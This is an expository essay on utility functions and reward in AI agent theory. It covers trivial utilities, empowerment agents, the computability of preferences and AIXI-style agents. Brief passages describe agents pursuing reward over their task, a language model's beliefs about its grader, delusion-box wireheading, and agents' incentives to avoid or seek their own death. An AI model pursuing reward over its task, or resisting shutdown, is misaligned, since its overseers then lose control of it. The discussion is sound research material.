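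Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan do not want to abandon reward, but they ask researchers to notice what they give up when they state a goal as a reward, and to stay open to alternatives such as constraints or logical formulas. *Agent-centric learning* (2025), which cites their paper, goes further and proposes a shift from maximising external reward to curating internal knowledge.

Bowling and colleagues had already answered part of the objection by arguing that people's behaviour may depart from the rational model without their goals doing so. This is a good reply for people who see their Allais choices as mistakes once the problem is explained, but not for those who stand by them. When options are incomparable, a defender can point out that the person on the beach eventually either walks or has breakfast, and that some reward fits whichever they do. This is true, but such a reward records only what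 the person did and doesn't show that they thought one option better.

### Utility 1 for whatever the agent does

The same move works for any agent whose history determines its next action. If π is its policy, we can define

U(history) = 1 if every action in it is the one π takes, and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows π always gets a utility of 1, and no policy can do better. If π depends only on the current state, a Markov reward is enough. Skalse and Abate's construction gives a reward of 0 for the action that π takes and −1 for any other.

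If a utility function can assign 1 to whatever a thing does and less to anything else, then even a thermostat or a rock lying still is a utility maximiser. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an article by AI Impacts, gives the example of a creature that only twitches. The article responds to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who used the point to argue that expected utility theorems do not show that advanced AI will pursue goals. AI Impacts maintains that the arguments behind those theorems still imply a pressure on agents to pursue goals.

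Agents that act at random are a partial exception. Choosing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is optimal under a reward that makes all three equally good, but so is always choosing rock. Skalse and Abate point out that no Markov reward makes the random policy the only optimal one.

This is consistent with the limits on what rewards can express. In the two-state example, one reward makes "always 1" the only optimal policy and another does the same for "always 2", but no reward favours both over the mixed policies. The trivial function also gives every departure from π the same score, so it cannot represent an agent that considers some mistakes worse than others.

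We can't use the function to predict what π will do, because we have to know what π does before we can calculate the function. Suppose two observers disagree about whether a robot will turn left or right at a junction it has never visited. Each can write such a function that fits everything the robot has done so far, and the two functions support opposite predictions.

The function cannot guide the agent either, because it gives 1 to whatever the agent decides. An engineer could build a program that runs a copy of π, labels the resulting action "1" and the others "0", and takes the action with the highest label. This program does maximise a utility function, but it would behave in exactly the same way if the engineer deleted the labels and ran π directly.

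A utility function is informative when it is much shorter than the behaviour it explains. In the four-room grid, with 104 cells and four actions, writing down a policy takes 208 bits, two for each cell. The trivial reward needs just as many, because it contains the policy. Naming a goal cell takes fewer than 7 bits. If we watch a robot head for the same cell from 30 places, we can predict roughly what it will do from the other 73. We can also predict that it will take another route if somebody blocks a doorway, whereas the trivial reward still favours walking into the obstacle.

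### Agents that look one step ahead

Some defenders of agents that maximise empowerment or minimise free energy at each step say that these agents cannot be redescribed as maximising reward. They argue that adding up either quantity over a lifetime does not give a meaningful amount of information, so there is no utility for the agent to maximise.

A utility only has to be a number that ranks the options, so a sum of bits can serve as one even if it isn't a meaningful amount of information. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes empowerment as a "universal utility" that assigns each state an intrinsic reward.

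The defenders are right that such an agent need not maximise the sum of its own empowerment. Suppose empowerment is 2 bits in a room, 1 bit in the corridor outside and 4 bits in a hall at the far end. An agent that always moves to the state with the highest empowerment within one step stays in the room and collects 20 bits over ten steps. An agent that spent one step in the corridor and the other nine in the hall would collect 1 + 9 × 4 = 37 bits.

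Experimenters have built agents of this kind. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), an agent in a world of blocks and lava calculated its empowerment over sequences of 15 actions, but compared only states one step away. It still built a bridge, apparently because each stage raised its empowerment a little. An agent following the same rule in the room above would never reach the hall.

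But the agent in the room does maximise other sums. If we count the empowerment of each state it enters and discount heavily enough, staying becomes the best policy. In this example, any γ below one third is low enough. Without discounting, we can use a reward that is 0 for the action the agent actually chooses and −1 for any other. The agent's lifetime total is then 0, the highest possible.

The argument needs one more step for agents that minimise free energy, because free energy depends on the agent's beliefs as well as on the state of the world. The agent's initial model and its history determine those beliefs, so a reward that may depend on the history can reproduce the agent's choices too.

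The claim that these agents maximise no lifetime sum is therefore false, but its defenders can say that the sum may be a poor description. The short rule "move to the neighbouring state with the most empowerment" can be used to predict what the agent will do in new buildings, whereas a reward of 0 or −1 copied from the agent's behaviour cannot.

### Description, training and pursuit

"This agent maximises reward" can mean that some reward describes its behaviour, that a reward trained it, or that it represents a reward and pursues it. These claims are independent enough that confusing them causes trouble:

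| System | A reward describes it | A reward trained it | It represents and pursues a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Yes | No | No |
| Robot trained only to copy its owner | Yes | No | No |
| Planning program that computes the best route for a written reward | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alex Turner's trash-collecting robot, if Turner is right about it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Michael Cohen's imagined agent with the magic box | Yes | Yes | Yes |

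Nearly every agent can be described as maximising some reward, but we learn nothing about the agent from this unless the reward is simple. Whether developers used a reward to train the agent is a separate question about its history, which they can answer from their records.

Whether an agent pursues reward is harder to establish. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* offers a behavioural test. An agent is a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without finishing its task over finishing the task without reward. For an agent trained to eat pizza, that means taking the reward and leaving the pizza. Because an agent can pass this test without explicitly representing reward, passing does not show how it works internally. Evidence about that has to come from changing what the agent believes about its reward and seeing whether its behaviour changes accordingly,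 as Højmark and colleagues did with a language model's beliefs about its grader.

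## What it means for a utility function to be computable

Abram Demski's essay *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* argues against a view it calls "reductive utility". On this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and a rational agent has a computable utility function on worlds. The computability requirement excludes some very simple preferences.

### Evaluating an infinite sequence

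Suppose we write each world as an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. No program can read all of it, so the definition requires only an approximation of its utility. A utility function U is computable if a single program, given any sequence and any permitted error ε above zero, reads as many symbols of the sequence as it needs, prints a number within ε of the sequence's utility, and halts.

The sequence could also record what the agent perceives. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) defines utility on infinite sequences of perceptions, and describes this as possibly its most philosophically questionable assumption. The mathematics of computability is much the same for both kinds of sequence.

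Discounted utilities are usually computable. Suppose the symbol for day t is 1 if the floor is clean that day, and a clean floor on day t is worth 1/2ᵗ. The days after the tenth are together worth at most 1/1024, so a program can read the first ten symbols, add up their value and halt with an error below 0.001.

Every computable utility function is continuous, meaning that if two sequences agree for long enough at the start, their utilities are close together. The proof is short:

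1. Run the program on a sequence w with permitted error ε. It halts, so it has read only finitely many symbols, say the first n.
2. Take any other sequence v with the same first n symbols. The program reads the same symbols, does the same calculations and prints the same number.
3. That number is within ε of U(w) and within ε of U(v), so U(w) and U(v) differ by at most 2ε.

All the symbols after the first n can therefore change the utility by no more than 2ε.

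A computable utility function on sequences of 0s and 1s must also be bounded above and below. With ε set to 1, the finite beginnings after which the program reads another symbol form a tree, in which each beginning has at most two continuations. By Kőnig's lemma, an infinite tree of this kind would contain an infinite path, and the program would never halt on that path. So the tree is finite, the program never reads more than some fixed number of symbols, and it can print only finitely many different answers.

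This excludes the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ units of utility if the first heads comes on toss n, because the possible prizes have no upper limit. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* does include unbounded computable utilities, but they require a single perception to have infinitely many possible values.

### A button that can always wait

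Demski's main example is an agent that can press a button on any day. Its utility is 10 if it presses the button on some day and −10 if it never does. We can write a world as a sequence with a 1 for each day the agent presses the button and a 0 for every other day, so 0001000… means it presses on day 4 only.

A program can try to evaluate this utility by looking for a 1 and printing 10 when it finds one, but on the sequence 0000… it searches forever. No other program can compute the utility either. Suppose one did, and we ran it on 0000… with a permitted error of 1. It would have to print a number no higher than −9 after reading, say, a million zeros. It would then print the same number on a sequence with a million zeros followed by a 1, although the utility of that sequence is 10. So no program that is right about every other sequence can evaluate the one in which the agent never presses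 the button.

Including the agent's source code in the description of the world doesn't solve the problem, because it may be impossible to work out from the code whether the agent will ever press the button.

Another option is to encode each world so that the first symbol is 1 if the agent ever presses the button and 0 if it never does. This makes the utility easy to compute, but then the string 1000… does not describe any world, because the first symbol means that the agent presses the button at some point and the 0s after it mean that it never does.

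Every such code has this defect. Suppose that every infinite string of 0s and 1s described a world, that every world had a description, and that programs could compute from it both the utility and what happens on each day. We could then write a program that computes the utility, stops if it is −10, and otherwise goes through the days until it finds the first press. This program would halt on every string, so it could give only finitely many answers, by the argument from Kőnig's lemma. There would then be a latest day it could report, and worlds in which the first press comes after that day would have no description, which contradicts the assumption that every world has one.

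A designer could also distinguish just two worlds, "pressed" and "never pressed", and store their utilities in a table. But the agent observes one day at a time, so it could still never confirm that it was in the "never pressed" world.

### A bet on whether a program halts

Suppose a machine runs a computer program, and we assign one unit of utility if the program ever halts. If the world is a record of the run, with 0 for each step on which the program is still running and 1 once it has halted, this is the button example with different numbers.

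A utility function can be uncomputable even if every world has a finite description. The forum discussion *Does the Utility Function Halt?* includes an example in which each world has a number, and the world's utility is 1 if that number encodes a program that halts and 0 if it encodes one that does not. This function is continuous, because an evaluator can read the whole number. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it halts, so no program can compute this utility for every world. Continuity, though necessary for computability, is therefore not sufficient.

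This difficulty arises only if the utility function covers infinitely many programs. For one particular program, the correct payment is either 1 or 0, and a one-line program can print it, although we may not know which line to write. More generally, if there are only finitely many worlds, a table of their utilities is enough to compute the function.

### Approximating from below and in the limit

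The button utility and the halting bet are uncomputable, but a program can approximate them. A utility function is lower semicomputable if some program prints a sequence of numbers that never decreases and approaches the true utility from below. The program doesn't have to determine how close each number is. For the button, the program prints −10 every day until the agent presses it, and 10 from then on. If the agent never presses it, −10 is the true utility, but the program can't confirm this on any given day.

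A utility function is limit computable if a program can produce estimates that converge to the true value, even if they go down as well as up. Suppose the machine deducts one unit of utility if its program halts. An estimator can print 0 until the program halts and −1 afterwards, which approaches the true value from above. No estimator can approach it from below, because on a run that never halts the estimate would eventually have to rise above −½, and the program might still halt at the next step, which would make the true value −1.

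For some utility functions, no program can even produce estimates that always approach the right value. Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if it presses the button on infinitely many days and 0 otherwise. If a program's estimates always approached the right value, we could feed it zeros (days without a press) until its estimate fell below ½, then ones (days with a press) until it rose above ½, and repeat this forever. The sequence would contain infinitely many ones, so the utility would be 1, but the estimates would keep falling below ½.

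| Utility | Computable | Lower semicomputable | Limit computable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean floors, discounted by half each day | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10 for ever pressing the button, −10 for never | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1 if a program halts, 0 if it never does | No | Yes | Yes |
| −1 if a program halts, 0 if it never does | No | No | Yes |
| 1 for pressing on infinitely many days, 0 otherwise | No | No | No |

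Each grade includes the one before it. A program that can compute a utility to within any chosen error can also approach it from below, by subtracting that error from each answer and never printing a lower number than before.

### When no policy is best

A utility function can be uncomputable and still be very easy to maximise, as the button utility is. An agent that presses on day 1 gets 10, the highest possible utility, and so does an agent that is certain to press on day 500.

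Now suppose that a first press on day t is worth 1 − 1/t and that never pressing is worth 0. Pressing is then worth 0.5 on day 2, 0.9 on day 10 and 0.99 on day 100. Waiting one more day is always better, but waiting forever is as bad as pressing on day 1, which is the worst day to press. Choosing the day at random does not help, because every possible result is below 1, so the average is too, and some fixed day beats it. There is therefore no optimal policy, although an agent willing to fall 0.01 short of 1 can press on day 100.

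This utility is lower semicomputable, like that of the original button, because a program can print 0 until the press and the exact value afterwards. The two examples have the same level of computability, but only one has an optimal policy.

If never pressing were worth 1 instead of 0, the utility would be continuous and computable, and the best policy would be to wait forever. Continuity guarantees an optimal policy when the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a continuous utility function for this reason. But the original button shows that an optimal policy can exist without continuity.

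A computable utility function doesn't guarantee that an agent can find the best option. Richter and Wong (1996), in *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, study a consumer who can use only quantities that a program can calculate. They cite known examples of computable utility functions for which no affordable bundle of goods with computable quantities is best. They also prove that a computable best bundle exists for every computable budget if a mixture of two bundles is always at least as good as the worse of the two, which is a common assumption in economics.

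### Does an agent have to compute its utility?

The simplest argument for requiring a utility function to be computable is that an agent has to use it. Richter and Wong write in *Computable Demand*, "I can't use a preference relation or utility function that I can't compute." If an agent chooses by searching through possible outcomes and scoring each one, some part of it must be able to compute the scores. Demski recalls that people in the circles where the essay appeared found it natural to say that an uncomputable human utility function would make sense only if the brain were uncomputable.

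That inference is unjustified, because a brain or a program can represent an uncomputable function by a finite description. One sentence is enough to describe the button utility. Acting on it can also be easy, since "press on day 1" is a very simple policy.

People also make choices all the time by judging which option is better, without evaluating complete outcomes. A general who wants to win a war can't calculate the probability of victory from everything the staff knows, but can often tell that holding a bridge makes victory more likely. Someone who finds a $100 bill can pick it up without working out what to spend it on.

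Richter and Wong describe a consumer who makes computable choices but cannot have a computable utility function. A program can calculate what this consumer buys at any prices and income, and the purchases never reveal a cycle of preferences. But they reveal that bundle x is better than bundle y, and that y is better than every bundle in a sequence that converges to x. Any utility function that explained these purchases would be discontinuous at x and therefore uncomputable. This seems to refute the claim that computable behaviour requires a computable utility function.

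The argument from learning is harder to answer. A program such as AlphaGo judges unfinished positions by a learned estimate, much as the general judges the bridge. Demski replied to the point about local judgements that a program has to learn such an estimate from feedback, which comes from evaluating finished games. So it is still reasonable to think that an agent must be able to compute the utility of a completely specified world, even if it seldom does.

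The button example shows a limit of this reply. A learner can get true evaluations only of histories in which somebody pressed the button, and all of those are worth 10, whether the agent pressed at once or waited 1,000 days. A learner that generalised from them would conclude that waiting is harmless, and might then wait forever. So an agent can't safely learn this utility from finished examples alone, although a designer could still state it directly.

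Whether anyone has such preferences is a separate question. In a review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, asks whether we need uncomputable utility functions. Kosoy finds discontinuous ones strange and poorly motivated, and would rather understand the computable case thoroughly before generalising. Demski wants a theory of rational preference broad enough to include the preferences people actually have.

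Under any computable utility function, the value of a first press on day t must approach the value of never pressing as t grows, if nothing else changes. For example, a first press on day t could be worth 20 × 0.99ᵗ − 10, and never pressing could be worth −10. This function is computable, but it makes a first press on day 1,000 worth about −9.999, almost as bad as never pressing. That conflicts with the view that keeping a promise, however late, is much better than never keeping it.

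People care about what happens after they die. Many would like humanity never to go extinct, and no finite stretch of history can confirm that it never will. A sceptic could argue that real preferences have deadlines, since a machine that pays out money when a program halts is no use to an owner who has died by then. If only the first 100 years count, a program can check them. But the wish for humanity never to go extinct has no deadline, which is at least a reason not to call such preferences irrational. Kosoy's advice to study the computable case first is still sensible, since a rational preference can be a bad place to start.

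### From computable preferences to computable utility

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not, in general, provide a way to compute the utility function. Economists and philosophers have since asked when computable choices or preferences lead to a computable utility.

*Recursive Rational Choice* (Lewis 1981) gave an early negative answer. It considers a choice function, which picks out the best options from each menu, and shows that no general procedure can carry out rational choice if the options form a continuum, like the points on a line, and a program has to work with rational approximations to them. This extended a result by Kramer about much weaker machines with a fixed, finite memory. Lewis returned to the subject in a 1985 article.

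In a 1999 article in the *Journal of Mathematical Economics*, Richter and Wong set a weaker requirement. Their consumer compares bundles of goods with computable quantities. The preference is computable if some program, given any two bundles, confirms that the first is strictly better whenever it is. If it is not better, the program may run forever. They prove that every computable preference has a computable utility function, and that every computable utility function produces a computable preference. Every computable preference is also continuous. Their proof has to avoid relying on indifference, because a program generally can't confirm that two bundles are equally good.

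The philosopher Josiah Lopez-Wild, in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, extends this kind of result to gambles. Lopez-Wild published the theorem in *Synthese* in 2025. The outcomes can be real numbers, infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, or points in any space that a list of basic points approximates in a computable way. A simple gamble has finitely many of these basic points as its outcomes, with rational probabilities. Lopez-Wild keeps von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and adds a stronger one, which has two parts:

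- Strict preferences survive small changes. If the agent prefers P to Q, it also prefers every gamble close enough to P over Q, and P over every gamble close enough to Q.
- For each simple gamble, one program can list regions that together contain every better gamble, and another can do the same for every worse gamble.

Under these conditions, a computable utility function represents the agent's preferences. The proof also shows how to compute it from the preferences, which a scientist would need to predict an agent's choices.

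For example, suppose the cleaning robot's owner compares a half-clean floor with a gamble that gives a clean floor with probability q and a filthy one otherwise. The utility of the half-clean floor is the q that makes the two equally good. No search can confirm that they are equally good, so we run two searches side by side. One tries to confirm that the half-clean floor is better than the gamble with q = ⅓, and the other that it is worse than the gamble with q = ⅔. At least one must succeed, because the utility cannot be both at most ⅓ and at least ⅔. Either result removes a third of the range from 0 to 1. We then repeat the process on the remaining range, which is narrower than 0.001 after 18 rounds.

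Lopez-Wild also proves a partial converse. If the space of outcomes is computably compact, every computable utility function on it produces preferences that meet all the conditions. A space is computably compact if a program, given any list of regions that together cover the space, can find how many regions from the start of the list are enough to cover it. The space of infinite sequences of 0s and 1s has this property, so the theorem holds in both directions for worlds written as such sequences. Whether the converse holds without compactness is an open question.

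Constructive mathematics has a stricter standard of proof, in which proving that something exists requires showing how to construct it. *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint* (2023) gives an example of preferences that satisfy constructive versions of the axioms but have no expected utility function. Lopez-Wild's proof uses ordinary logic, so it can, for instance, treat an agent that is indifferent between all gambles as a separate case without providing a way to tell whether a given agent is like that.

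A computable version of Savage's theorem would have to yield probabilities as well as utilities. Lopez-Wild's *Computable Qualitative Probability* takes a step towards one by computing probabilities from judgements about which of two events is more likely. The method divides all the possibilities into many equally likely events, then compares the event in question with groups of them. If rain is more likely than 422 of 1,024 such events combined, but less likely than 423, its probability is about 0.41. Lopez-Wild leaves a computable Savage theorem to future work, and nobody appears to have published one yet.

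The button preference satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's original conditions, since it ranks gambles by the expected value of a utility that is always 10 or −10, but it violates Lopez-Wild's additional condition. An even chance of pressing on day 1 or never pressing has expected utility 0. Pressing on day n for certain has utility 10, so the agent prefers it to this gamble, however large n is. As n grows, pressing on day n gets arbitrarily close to never pressing, because the two histories agree for longer. Never pressing has utility −10, so it is worse than the even gamble, even though gambles arbitrarily close to it are better.

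Half of the second part still holds. A program can list every gamble better than a given simple gamble, because if a gamble makes a press more likely, the program can confirm this by counting only the presses up to some finite day. It cannot list every worse gamble, because that would require ruling out a press on every later day.

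## Universal agents with a utility function in place of reward

An agent that maximises expected utility needs probabilities as well as utilities. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that starts out knowing almost nothing about its surroundings and gets its probabilities by considering every environment that a program could simulate. AIXI maximises reward, but several researchers have replaced it with a utility function. Their work shows which utility functions such an agent could use.

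### AIXI

Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that takes the agent's actions and gives probabilities for the observations and rewards that follow. A hypothesis ν has a starting weight of

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

where K(ν), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. A hypothesis that needs 10 more bits therefore starts out 1,024 times less likely. After each observation, AIXI multiplies every weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that observation, and rescales the results. It then looks ahead through every possible sequence of actions and observations, and follows the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over all the hypotheses.

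*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under these starting weights, although some agents earn more in particular environments. The value of this guarantee depends on the weights, which vary with the programming language used to measure program length. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a bad choice of language can prevent AIXI from ever learning to act optimally. Under some weights, AIXI expects disaster if it departs from a particular policy, so it follows that policy as long as the policy does tolerably well, and never tests that expectation.

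No program can do all this, because calculating K requires knowing which shorter programs eventually halt, and no program can work that out in every case. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that AIXI as first defined is not even limit computable, so no program can produce a series of guesses that always settles on AIXI's next action. One obstacle is that two actions may have equal values, in which case a program's estimates of them can grow more accurate while the order of the two keeps switching forever. The other is that the original definition of value counts only futures in which the agent survives forever, which no finite calculation can confirm. Leike and Hutter avoided both obstacles by accepting any action within ε of the best and counting each reward as it arrives. The resulting agent is limit computable, though nobody can tell when its current answer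 is final.

Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) also describes a computable version that does at least as well as any agent whose program has at most l bits and runs for at most t steps per action. This version needs on the order of t × 2^l steps per action, and for programs of 1,000 bits, 2^l is roughly 10³⁰¹.

### Earlier replacements for the reward

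In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) objected that an agent built to maximise reward has a goal that does not match human goals. Dewey proposed "value learners", which start out uncertain of their utility function but know what counts as evidence about it. For example, a robot might be 80% sure that its owner cares most about clean floors and 20% sure that the owner cares most about quiet. It would score each plan under both utility functions and weight the scores by those probabilities. The designer has to specify what counts as evidence for a utility function instead of writing the function itself, and a mistake in that specification could be just as harmful.

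*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes a way to stop agents from using a delusion box to give themselves pleasing observations. The agent infers the most probable model of its environment and computes utility from the state of that model. Hibbard compares the agent to someone who cares about their dogs while the dogs are out of sight in the kitchen. A film on television changes what the owner sees without changing what the owner believes about the dogs. The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function must include specifications that the agent can match to parts of the model, such as descriptions or pictures of a person. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard supported the proposal with two worked examples but did not give a general proof.

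Alex Mennen's forum post *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) reasons that the program running the world and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens. Mennen therefore defines utility on pairs of a program and a sequence of actions, and weights each program q by 2 to the power of minus its length:

value of a policy = Σ 2^(−length of q) × U(q, actions)

Like any utility function on worlds, U gives a cleaning robot no incentive to tape over its dust sensor. But the definition of U has to identify a floor in every program that fits the robot's observations, including one that tracks individual particles and has no variable for floors.

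Mennen also assumes that U is bounded and continuous in the agent's actions. Without continuity, an agent that recalculates every day can put off a valuable action forever, such as pressing a button that is worth 1 − 1/t if pressed on day t. For such cases, Mennen suggests that the agent choose on the first day a policy whose value is within some tiny ε of the best achievable, and never reconsider.

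### Hypotheses that stop predicting

Cole Wyeth and Hutter developed a more general theory in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. In this theory, the environment need not send any reward. The agent maximises the expected value of a utility function u on histories, and the discounted sum of rewards is one possible u.

The utility function u applies to whole histories, but some hypotheses predict only the beginning of one. For example, a program might give probabilities for three observations and then run forever without producing a fourth. No algorithm can identify all such programs, so nobody can remove them all from the list. This problem is easy to overlook with rewards, because an agent can add them up as they arrive.

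AIXI's probabilities therefore may not add up to 1. Suppose the next observation is either 0 or 1, and hypotheses with a tenth of the total weight have stopped. The others might give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, which leaves 0.1 unassigned. Mathematicians call an assignment of this kind a semimeasure. It gives each finite history x a probability ν(x), and the probabilities of the possible next steps may add up to less than ν(x). The difference is the semimeasure loss:

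L(x) = ν(x) − [ν(x followed by 0) + ν(x followed by 1)]

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpreted the loss as the probability that the agent dies, since a dead agent observes nothing more. They proved that an agent that maximises return treats the loss exactly like a chance of entering a permanent state with a reward of 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, nothing is worse than this state, and an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death whenever it can earn anything by living. If all rewards are negative, the same agent seeks certain death, even though subtracting a constant from every reward would ordinarily not affect an agent's choices.

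Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too.

They also proved that AIXI becomes ever more confident that it will survive, whatever the real risk. Suppose one hypothesis says that the agent has a 10% chance of dying at each step, and another makes the same predictions without the risk. Each step the agent survives favours the safe hypothesis, and after 20 steps the odds of that hypothesis against the risky one have grown by a factor of about 8. The agent never observes the evidence that would favour the risky hypothesis. It can still believe that an action it never takes, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

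Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the loss corresponds to a risk of death. Their doubt seems justified, because a program stuck in a loop makes no prediction, so it doesn't predict the agent's death. They instead propose treating the loss as ignorance about how the history continues, so the missing probability could belong to any continuation. Each way of dividing it among the continuations gives an ordinary probability distribution, and the agent's beliefs are the set of all these distributions.

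### The worst way of filling in the gap

An agent with a set of distributions still needs one number for each policy. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, which here equals the expected utility under the worst way of filling in the missing probability. For a utility that is never negative, the formula is

Choquet value = ∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db

For each level b, ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that the utility is at least b no matter how the unfinished histories continue. We can also calculate the value history by history. For each finite history x after which the hypothesis can stop, we multiply L(x) by the lowest utility of any infinite history that begins with x. We then sum these products and add the contribution from histories that never stop.

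Wyeth and Hutter's example is an environment with two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 and is safe. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a one-half chance that the predictions stop before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is weighted by 1/2ᵗ.

- Always taking action 1 is worth ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1.
- An agent that always takes action 2 receives payment t with probability 1/2ᵗ. On the death reading this is worth 2 × (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so the agent prefers action 1.

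The Choquet value of action 2 is higher because rewards in this environment are always 1 or 2, so the worst continuation after the predictions stop gives a reward of 1 at every step instead of 0. The agent is sure of at least 1 per step, which contributes 1 to the value. It also gets an extra 1 at step t with probability 1/2ᵗ, which adds ¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = ⅓. Action 2 now has a value of 4/3, and the agent prefers it.

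We can also subtract a constant from both rewards and see what changes:

| Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Death: value of action 1 | Death: value of action 2 | Choquet value of action 1 | Choquet value of action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 4/3 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| −2 and −1 | −2 | −1/3 | −2 | −5/3 |

Under the death interpretation, the agent's preference changes between the first and second rows, although the gap between the rewards is the same. In the bottom row, the agent would rather die at once, for a value of 0, than take either action. The Choquet values of the two actions always differ by ⅓, so an agent that uses them makes the same choice wherever the designer sets zero on the reward scale.

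But the Choquet value does depend on which rewards the designer counts as possible. If the list of possible rewards includes 0, the worst continuation gives 0 forever, and action 2 is worth 2/3 again. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings agree in general when rewards are never negative and 0 is among them. So a designer could make the agent switch from action 2 to action 1 by adding to the list a reward that the environment never gives, which is a strange reason for a decision to change. Wyeth and Hutter say that treating the loss as ignorance does not justify assuming the worst, and suggest seeking a principled way to distribute the missing probability.

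The death reading also has the advantage of letting the designer assign a separate utility to each history that ends. The designer could assign a higher utility to a history that ends after the work is done than to any that continues. The Choquet integral cannot express this preference, because it gives an unfinished history the utility of its worst continuation.

### Which utilities have a best policy

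Wyeth and Hutter prove that a continuous utility function guarantees an optimal policy even when some hypotheses stop predicting. If the end of predictions is interpreted as the agent's death, the utility function must be continuous on finite as well as infinite histories, so the difference in utility between dying on day t and living forever must approach zero as t grows. This excludes an agent that loses 10 units of utility if it ever dies, however late.

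They also prove that if the utility function is continuous, lower semicomputable and never negative, the Choquet value of the best policy is lower semicomputable. For any one policy, a program lists finite histories, finds lower bounds on their probabilities and on the utilities of their worst continuations, and combines these into an estimate that never falls. It does this for more and more policies and keeps the highest estimate. The standard value on the death reading is generally not lower semicomputable when some rewards are negative. Missing probability then raises the value, so the program may have to lower its estimate when it finds that a hypothesis makes further predictions.

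An estimate that only rises helps only a little in choosing between policies, because the policy with the lower estimate may still overtake the other. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that their theorem does not directly improve on Leike and Hutter's limit-computable agent. But it can help prove that Hutter's computable version of AIXI approaches AIXI as its limits on computation time and program length grow.

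The button example fails the conditions of both theorems because its utility (10 for ever pressing, −10 for never pressing) is not continuous. Without continuity, the same utility function can have an optimal policy in one environment and none in another. Suppose the utility depends on a light that comes on when a press succeeds. If pressing always works, pressing on day 1 is optimal. But a universal agent must also handle environments where a press can fail. If the agent has only one try and a press on day t succeeds with probability 1 − 1/t, waiting another day always improves the odds, but waiting forever guarantees −10, so no policy is best.

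The Choquet value of the light is still lower semicomputable. If we add 10 to the utility to avoid negative numbers, the worst continuation of any history without the light is worth 0, because the light might never come on. A policy is therefore worth 20 times the probability that the light comes on, and a program can approach that probability from below by listing the finite histories in which the light comes on. Continuity is sufficient for lower semicomputability but not necessary.

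### Utilities with no upper limit

A utility function can also cause trouble by being unbounded. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, Peter de Blanc proved that an agent with beliefs like AIXI's cannot use expected utility to choose between policies if its utility is computable and unbounded. The proof makes three assumptions:

1. The agent gives every computable environment a probability above zero, and a program can calculate a positive lower bound on that probability from the environment's code.
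2. Utility depends only on the infinite sequence of the agent's perceptions.
3. For any number m, a program can find a finite sequence of perceptions, consistent with those so far, that guarantees a utility above m. Every computable utility function with no upper limit on the sequences still possible satisfies this condition.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If the utility is unbounded below in the same way, the expected utility is undefined.

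The proof uses the fact that short programs can print enormous numbers. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs on a list prints before halting. B is uncomputable, and for any computable function f, B(n) is larger than f(n) for infinitely many n. For each n, de Blanc builds an environment that runs the program that prints B(n) and then gives the agent perceptions with a utility of at least B(n), whatever the agent does. The code for this environment is only slightly longer than that program, so the environment's probability falls no faster than some computable function of n. For infinitely many n, B(n) is therefore larger than 1 divided by that probability, and the environment adds at least 1 to the expected utility. A sum with infinitely many such terms has no finite total.

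This does not affect Wyeth and Hutter's continuous utilities. Their agents have finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, and any continuous utility on such histories is bounded. Without continuity, the utility can be unbounded. Suppose a history has utility t if a light first turns on in day t, and 0 if the light never turns on. This utility is lower semicomputable and meets de Blanc's third condition, so every policy has infinite expected utility and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another.

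De Blanc considers a bounded utility function the simplest remedy. Another remedy is an uncomputable utility function, such as one equal to the Kolmogorov complexity of the agent's perceptions. Suppose the i-th program on a list has a probability proportional to 1/2ⁱ. It takes roughly log₂ i bits to identify that program by its number, so the complexity of the perceptions it produces grows only about as fast as log₂ i, and the expected utility is finite. Nobody would want an agent that seeks complicated perceptions for their own sake, but the example shows that an uncomputable utility can have a well-defined expected value under beliefs for which no unbounded computable utility of perceptions has one.

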